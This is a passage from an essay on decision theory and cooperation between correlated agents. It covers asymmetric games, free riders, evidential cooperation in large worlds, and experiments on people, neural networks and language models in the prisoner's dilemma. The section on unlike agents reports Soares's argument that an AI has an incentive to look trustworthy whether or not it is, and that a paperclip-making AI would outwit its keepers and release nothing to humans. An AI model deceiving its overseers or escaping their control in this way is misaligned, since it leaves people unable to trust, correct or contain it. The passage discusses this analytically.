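One contributor argued that Dai's original method could succeed if the copies had the right beliefs. He required each copy to be certain what would follow from picking each letter, and to be right about both the payoff she would actually get and what would have happened if she alone had picked the other letter. He then went through every possible set of beliefs and found that only winning ones met these requirements. In one of them, copy 1 believes that copy 2 will pick B whatever copy 1 does, and copy 2 believes that copy 1 will pick A whatever copy 2 does.

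Vladimir Nesov, another contributor, objected that nobody had explained how a copy would arrive at such certainty. A copy's beliefs should come from a general way of reasoning about mathematics, and nothing in the problem gives copy 1 a reason to expect copy 2 to pick B rather than A. I would add that the surviving beliefs do not involve correlation, because each copy treats the other's letter as fixed, just as a causal theorist would. The example therefore seems to confirm Dai's point that correlation between the acts does not solve the problem.

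Choosing a policy still requires correlation. The method works because both copies choose the same policy. Suppose two agents with different source code play the game, and agent 1 breaks ties alphabetically while agent 2 breaks them in reverse. Agent 1 chooses AB and agent 2 chooses BA, so both pick A and get nothing, even though both considered whole policies and found the same two best ones. They would do better to toss coins, which would earn them $5 each on average. Dai claimed only that his method works for agents with the same source code and preferences.

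### When the options do not correspond

In the prisoner's dilemma, swapping the two players changes nothing, so it is clear what it means for B to do the same as A. Many games lack this symmetry. Suppose A can give B a map, which would lower A's payoff by 1 and raise B's by 3. B can give A up to two loaves of bread, each of which would lower B's payoff by 1 and raise A's by 2. A has two options and B has three, and none of B's options is the same act as giving away a map. Even if the players are very similar, A can't infer from that alone what her giving the map would indicate about B.

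The psychologists Fischer and Savranevski (2023) recognise this difficulty in *The effect of similarity perceptions on human cooperation and confrontation*. They say that in an asymmetric game one must first decide which outcomes count as the players acting alike, perhaps by how close their payoffs are. This would settle which outcomes count, but closeness of payoffs has no obvious connection with similarity of reasoning.

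Another proposal is for each player to choose as if she might occupy either position. She picks one policy for both the player with the map and the player with the bread, aiming to maximise their average payoff. If the first gives the map and the second gives both loaves, A gets 3 and B gets 1, an average of 2. No other policy does better, and if neither gives anything the average is 0. Both players now choose from the same policies, so the game is symmetrical again, and players who reason alike will choose the same policy.

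The AI researcher Paul Christiano suggests a similar rule of thumb, being generous to people who would have been generous to you if your situations had been reversed. This is appealing, but it can be demanding. Suppose B has no bread. Giving the map still raises the average, from 0 to 1, so under this method A should give it. But A already knows that she has the map and that B can do nothing for her. She has a reason to give it only if she is updateless about which position she occupies, or if she thinks her generosity is evidence that someone else will be generous to her.

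The method also requires a common unit for the two players' payoffs. If we measured B's payoffs in units half as large, each loaf B gives would lower B's payoff by 2 and still raise A's by 2, so giving bread would no longer raise the average.

Dai described a game in which even a common unit does not help. The players are identical except in what they want.

| | B plays C | B plays D |
|---|---|---|
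| **A plays C** | 0, 0 | 4, 5 |
| **A plays D** | 5, 4 | 0, 0 |

The players should choose different letters, but each prefers to be the one who plays D. The two good outcomes both average 4.5. If the players run the same program and agree on who is A and who is B, they can break this tie as the numbered copies did, though one of them gets only 4. If they run different programs, they may break it differently and get nothing.

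Dai suspected that agents with different code and different preferences may have no general way to reach a good and fair outcome just by each pursuing its own aims and taking logical correlations into account. He suggested first specifying a fair way to combine their preferences, then working out how to get agents to join.

### Free riders

Agents who take correlation into account can also do worse than one who doesn't. Suppose a group consists of two TDT agents and one CDT agent, and all three know the group's makeup. Someone picks two at random to play the prisoner's dilemma, without telling either whom she is playing.

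In Dai's example of three agents who differ only in their beliefs, each of the two TDT agents expects 1.5 from cooperating, since she meets the other TDT agent half the time, and 1 from defecting. So they both cooperate. The CDT agent defects and gets 4, because she always meets a cooperator.

Dai called this the problem of the "stupid winner". It seems to give each TDT agent a reason to stop being correlated with the other. Whether an agent would gain by doing so depends on what the other TDT agent does.

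| What happens | Expected payoff of the first TDT agent |
|---|---|
| Both TDT agents cooperate | 1.5 |
| She alone starts to defect, and nobody notices | 2.5 |
| She alone starts to defect, and the other TDT agent notices and defects too | 1 |
| Both start to defect for the same reasons | 1 |

In the second row, she gets 4 against the other TDT agent and 1 against the CDT agent. She gains 1 compared with cooperating, but falls short of the CDT agent's 4 because she has only one cooperator to exploit.

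A TDT agent has little reason to expect the second row. The other TDT agent runs the same algorithm and faces the same temptation, so if one finds the argument for leaving convincing, the other probably will too. Yudkowsky gave roughly this answer when Dai suggested that a TDT agent would turn itself into a CDT agent before such a game. Yudkowsky said that anything that would make a TDT agent want to do this should simply make it defect, without changing its code.

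Dai replied that the change would disguise the agent. If opponents can read an agent's source code, they may treat an agent that started out as CDT differently from one that follows TDT, and after the change they could not tell which it was. Nesov answered that if this trick worked, many agents would use it, and opponents would become suspicious of anything that looked like a CDT agent.

Yudkowsky also compared the CDT agent to a piece of cardboard with "defect" written on it. The cardboard would get 4 as well, without being clever. It has an advantage because its act depends on nobody else's, but for the same reason it cannot adapt to a game that rewards something different. Still, Yudkowsky accepted that a small group might do better by defecting if it was uncorrelated with a large group of cooperators but looked just like them. He added that this assumes the small group can decide first,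 in some logical sense that his theory could not yet describe.

The same reasoning applies to larger populations. If a fraction f of an agent's possible opponents follow TDT, each TDT agent expects 3f if they all cooperate and 1 if they all defect, so they cooperate when f exceeds one-third. An undetected defector expects 4f + (1 − f), or 3f + 1, which is 1 more than the cooperators get. Each agent that switches to defecting lowers f, and once f falls below one-third, the remaining TDT agents defect too.

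Dai thought Yudkowsky's replies missed part of his point. Dai was asking whether people who are not yet TDT agents should want to become them. Someone whose choice is uncorrelated with the TDT agents' choices, and who can conceal this, does better here by not becoming one. Yudkowsky's argument shows that a TDT agent would choose to remain one, but it gives no reason for anyone else to become one.

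### Unlike agents

TDT agents cooperate with each other because it raises their payoffs, not because they value cooperation. Soares has stressed this in reply to the hope that an advanced AI that cares only about making paperclips might leave humanity a few stars or galaxies, because an agent that follows a theory like FDT would be generous to others.

To show what is wrong with this, he describes someone who puts a million dollars in one box and a thousand in another, and lets an FDT agent take either or both. Unlike the predictor in Newcomb's problem, this person pays no attention to what the agent will do, so the agent takes both boxes, just as it would defect against a rock with "cooperate" written on it.

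The paperclip maker could have a reason to share the universe with humans if they decided whether to release it by working out whether it would share. Suppose instead they inspect its code, cannot fully understand it, and guess there is a 50 per cent chance it would give them half the universe. They expect a quarter of the universe on average, so they release it. But they would also have released a treacherous AI, because it would have looked the same to them. The gap between r and s is therefore zero, and the AI loses nothing by keeping everything. The humans' 50 per cent estimate gives it no reason to share, just as a high overall chance that B cooperates gives A no reason to cooperate.

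Soares adds that an AI has an incentive to look trustworthy whether or not it is. He thinks people who understood it well enough to tell the difference could instead use that understanding to build an AI that shared their aims. In practice, he expects a paperclip-making AI to outwit its keepers long before any bargain.

The one exception he allows is that an FDT agent would cooperate even with the rock if enough of its other opponents cooperated only with agents that did so. He imagines a world in which 10 per cent of opponents are rocks and 90 per cent treat an agent the way it would treat a rock. He doubts that the real universe resembles this, because alien trading partners would have to offer the AI more than it could gain by keeping what humans wanted.

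The argument shows that a theory like FDT does not by itself make agents kind. The claim that humans have almost nothing to bargain with is less certain, because it depends on predictions about how well people will understand AI systems and about who else exists. Decision theory does not settle either question.

### Cooperating across a large universe

In 2017 Oesterheld proposed that people should cooperate with similar agents elsewhere in the universe, even if no signal could ever pass between them. This is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds. If the universe is big enough, it probably contains many agents who reason somewhat as we do but want different things. If we take their aims into account, that gives us evidence that they take ours into account, and everyone may be better off.

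Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, turns this into a game. Each agent has a type, which covers her values and her circumstances. For an agent of type t, the expected value of everyone's behavior is

EU(t) = u(t, t) + (n − 1) × Σ p(t′ | t) u(t′, t).

Here n is the number of agents, p(t′ | t) is the probability she assigns to any other agent being of type t′, and u(t′, t) is the value that an agent of type t′ produces for type t. The sum runs over all types, including her own. The formula assumes that the contributions of different agents add together, so it suits someone who cares about total well-being in the universe but not someone who cares about the average.

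If n is large, the second term is so much bigger than the first that an agent can ignore what she produces for herself in her own part of the universe. She then only needs to consider how the other agents behave, including those who share her type. A compromise benefits an agent of type t if she expects to gain more from other types compromising than she expects to lose from her own type compromising.

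For example, suppose there are two types, and each agent can give up 1 unit of value for her own type to produce 3 units for the other. An agent assigns probability b to any other agent being of the other type. If everyone cooperates, she expects to gain 3b and lose 1 − b for each other agent, so she benefits if b exceeds one-quarter. If she is sure that everyone shares her type, she has nobody to trade with.

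Gains can shrink quickly as b falls. Suppose each agent has a fixed stock of resources, and each type gets value from resources in each place equal to the square root of the amount spent there. If b is one-half for both types, each agent does best by splitting her resources evenly, and both types gain about 41 per cent compared with no trade. At b = 0.25, each agent should spend only a tenth of her resources on the other type, and the gain is about 5 per cent. At b = 0.1, it is about 0.6 per cent. Treutlein, following Armstrong, calls this a "double decrease": each type values the other's help less because it expects fewer such agents, and each also gives less. Gains fall more slowly if value grows with the logarithm of resources.

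A supporter might hope that the number of agents makes up for weak correlation with each of them. Oesterheld compares this to a box of a million balls, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being blue. Any given ball is probably not blue, but the box almost certainly contains hundreds that are. Likewise, even if your choice has only a small chance of being correlated with any particular agent's, it could be evidence about many of them.

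This shows that the total effect can be large if the chances are fairly independent. But it does not show that cooperating is worthwhile, because the losses also grow with the number of agents. Suppose half of all agents share your type, and your choice is strong evidence about what they do, with a gap of 1 between r and s, but very weak evidence about the other half, with a gap of 0.001. For each other agent, cooperating then gains you 0.5 × 0.001 × 3, or 0.0015, and loses you 0.5. A larger universe multiplies both figures. The proposal therefore works only if agents with other values are nearly as correlated with you as agents who share yours. That might be true if values have little influence on how agents reason about decisions, but nobody has measured that influence.

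Agents who want to cooperate must also agree on a compromise without talking. Treutlein proves that they must all maximise the same weighted sum of their values to reach an outcome where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. He points out that setting the weights by putting everyone's values on a common scale can leave some agents worse off than if they had not taken part. He prefers the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of everyone's gains over what they would get without an agreement. It follows from a few plausible principles, so agents who cannot communicate might all settle on it.

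To apply the Nash bargaining solution, the agents need to know what would happen without an agreement. In ordinary bargaining, this is what each side does if talks break down, but these agents never talk. A group of agents might also do better by making a separate compromise among themselves, and Treutlein shows that this can make the Nash solution unstable. Some stable compromise always exists if contributions are additive and each group expects outsiders to respond in the way that is worst for it. If outsiders would instead pursue their own aims, there may be no stable compromise, because two agents who cooperate can harm a third.

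Treutlein also asks which outcomes correlated agents could settle into. He uses Wolfgang Spohn's idea of a dependency equilibrium, a set of beliefs about everyone's acts under which no agent would expect to do better, conditional on choosing a different act. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is a dependency equilibrium, but so is any outcome that everyone prefers to what they would get by choosing independently. The theory therefore permits cooperation but doesn't explain why agents would arrive at one compromise rather than another. Tennenholtz's theorem about programs has a similar problem.

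Correlation may run only one way. Alice might take her choice as evidence about Bob's, Bob his as evidence about Charlie's, and Charlie his as evidence about Alice's, with none of them seeing any evidence in the other direction. This is possible if they know different things. Two supporters of the idea think Alice should help Charlie, even though her choice gives her no evidence about his. If she helps the person whose choice is evidence about hers, she has evidence that Bob will do the same, which would mean helping Alice.

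This assumes that correlation should affect the choice. In 2021 MacAskill and colleagues argued that someone who is fairly confident in CDT should often follow EDT anyway. If EDT is right and there are many correlated agents, far more is at stake in each choice, so even a small chance that EDT is right can be reason enough to follow it. Critics compare this to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises an enormous but very unlikely reward in return. The comparison is fair for someone who thinks EDT is almost certainly false, but less so for someone who finds the arguments between the two theories evenly balanced.

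### Experiments on similarity

Psychologists and computer scientists have tested whether people and machines cooperate more with opponents they think are similar. Fischer and Savranevski use a rule that Fischer developed for people playing a game once. A player estimates the probability that she and her opponent will make the same choice. She cooperates if it exceeds

(T − S) / (T − S + R − P),

where T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, S for cooperating against a defector, R for mutual cooperation and P for mutual defection. With the usual payoffs this is 4/6, or two-thirds, the same figure that EDT gives. They count 78 basic types of game with two players and two options each, and find that in 57 of them at least one player's best choice by this rule can depend on how similar she thinks her opponent is.

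The rule was tested on pairs of strangers who met briefly before playing single-round games. The pairs played eight versions of three games: the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and a coordination game called the battle of the sexes. Players' choices depended on both the payoffs and how similar they thought their opponent was to them.

This does not show that people reason as EDT recommends. Fischer and Savranevski let impressions of similarity form naturally instead of assigning them at random. People who liked a stranger might both see her as similar and want to be kind to her.

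*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) studies a prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs in which two players each submit a program. Each program receives a number indicating how different the two programs are, and cooperates if that number is at or below its own threshold. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program.

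If both thresholds are 1, the difference never exceeds 1 and both programs always cooperate. Suppose one player lowers her threshold to 0.9 to defect a little more. Both programs now receive a difference that is 0.1 higher, so hers cooperates 80 per cent of the time and her opponent's 90 per cent. She gains 0.2 from her own defections but loses 0.3 because her opponent's program cooperates less, so her payoff falls from 3 to 2.9. Neither player can gain by changing her threshold. As with programs that read each other's code, the players' choices have ordinary causal effects, so a causal theorist could submit such a program too.

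Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, and learning programs tend to reach it. Oesterheld and colleagues trained neural networks on a more complicated version of the game, in which full cooperation is worth −1 to each player and full defection −5. The networks took turns adjusting to each other. In 26 runs without preparation, they generally learned to defect, with an average payoff of about −5.26. In another 28 runs, each network first practised cooperating with copies of itself and defecting against random opponents. Twenty-six of these runs ended in partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77.

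The result shows that cooperation based on similarity can partly survive further training. The networks cooperated almost fully after the preparation, and much less by the end. The result does not show that networks discover this kind of cooperation by themselves, since the preparation taught them the basic pattern.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, had nine language models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar it was to the other player, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10, and recorded ten decisions at each level. Six models always defected at 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100 per cent, and began to cooperate fully somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 per cent, in seven of ten decisions, and never at 100 per cent. The older GPT-4o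 mixed cooperation and defection throughout.

The models' written reasoning suggests why they differ. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker that it could not influence, much as CDT does. Others treated the score as the probability that both players would choose the same act, but they still had to decide what the other player would do if it did not match. Most assumed it would defect, and a few assumed it would do the opposite of whatever they did. With the usual payoffs, a player should cooperate if the score is above one-third under the first assumption, but only if it is above two-thirds under the second. A single similarity score therefore leaves out information that an agent needs to choose.

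The models were also poor at judging whether a score was relevant. In another test, Kundu and colleagues told them which set of questions the score came from. It made little difference whether the questions concerned decision theory, moral dilemmas or everyday interests. The models were told that some scores came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which cannot be evidence about how anyone will play. Of the five models in this test, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B generally ignored such scores, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100 per cent. Three models in the main experiment cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable.

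This makes the earlier results harder to interpret. A model that cooperates because of a coin-toss score is not responding to evidence about its opponent, even if it writes about shared decisions in its reasoning. It may be responding to the word "similar", or repeating arguments about cooperation from its training data. Some models cooperated less when Kundu and colleagues described the score as measuring difference instead of similarity.
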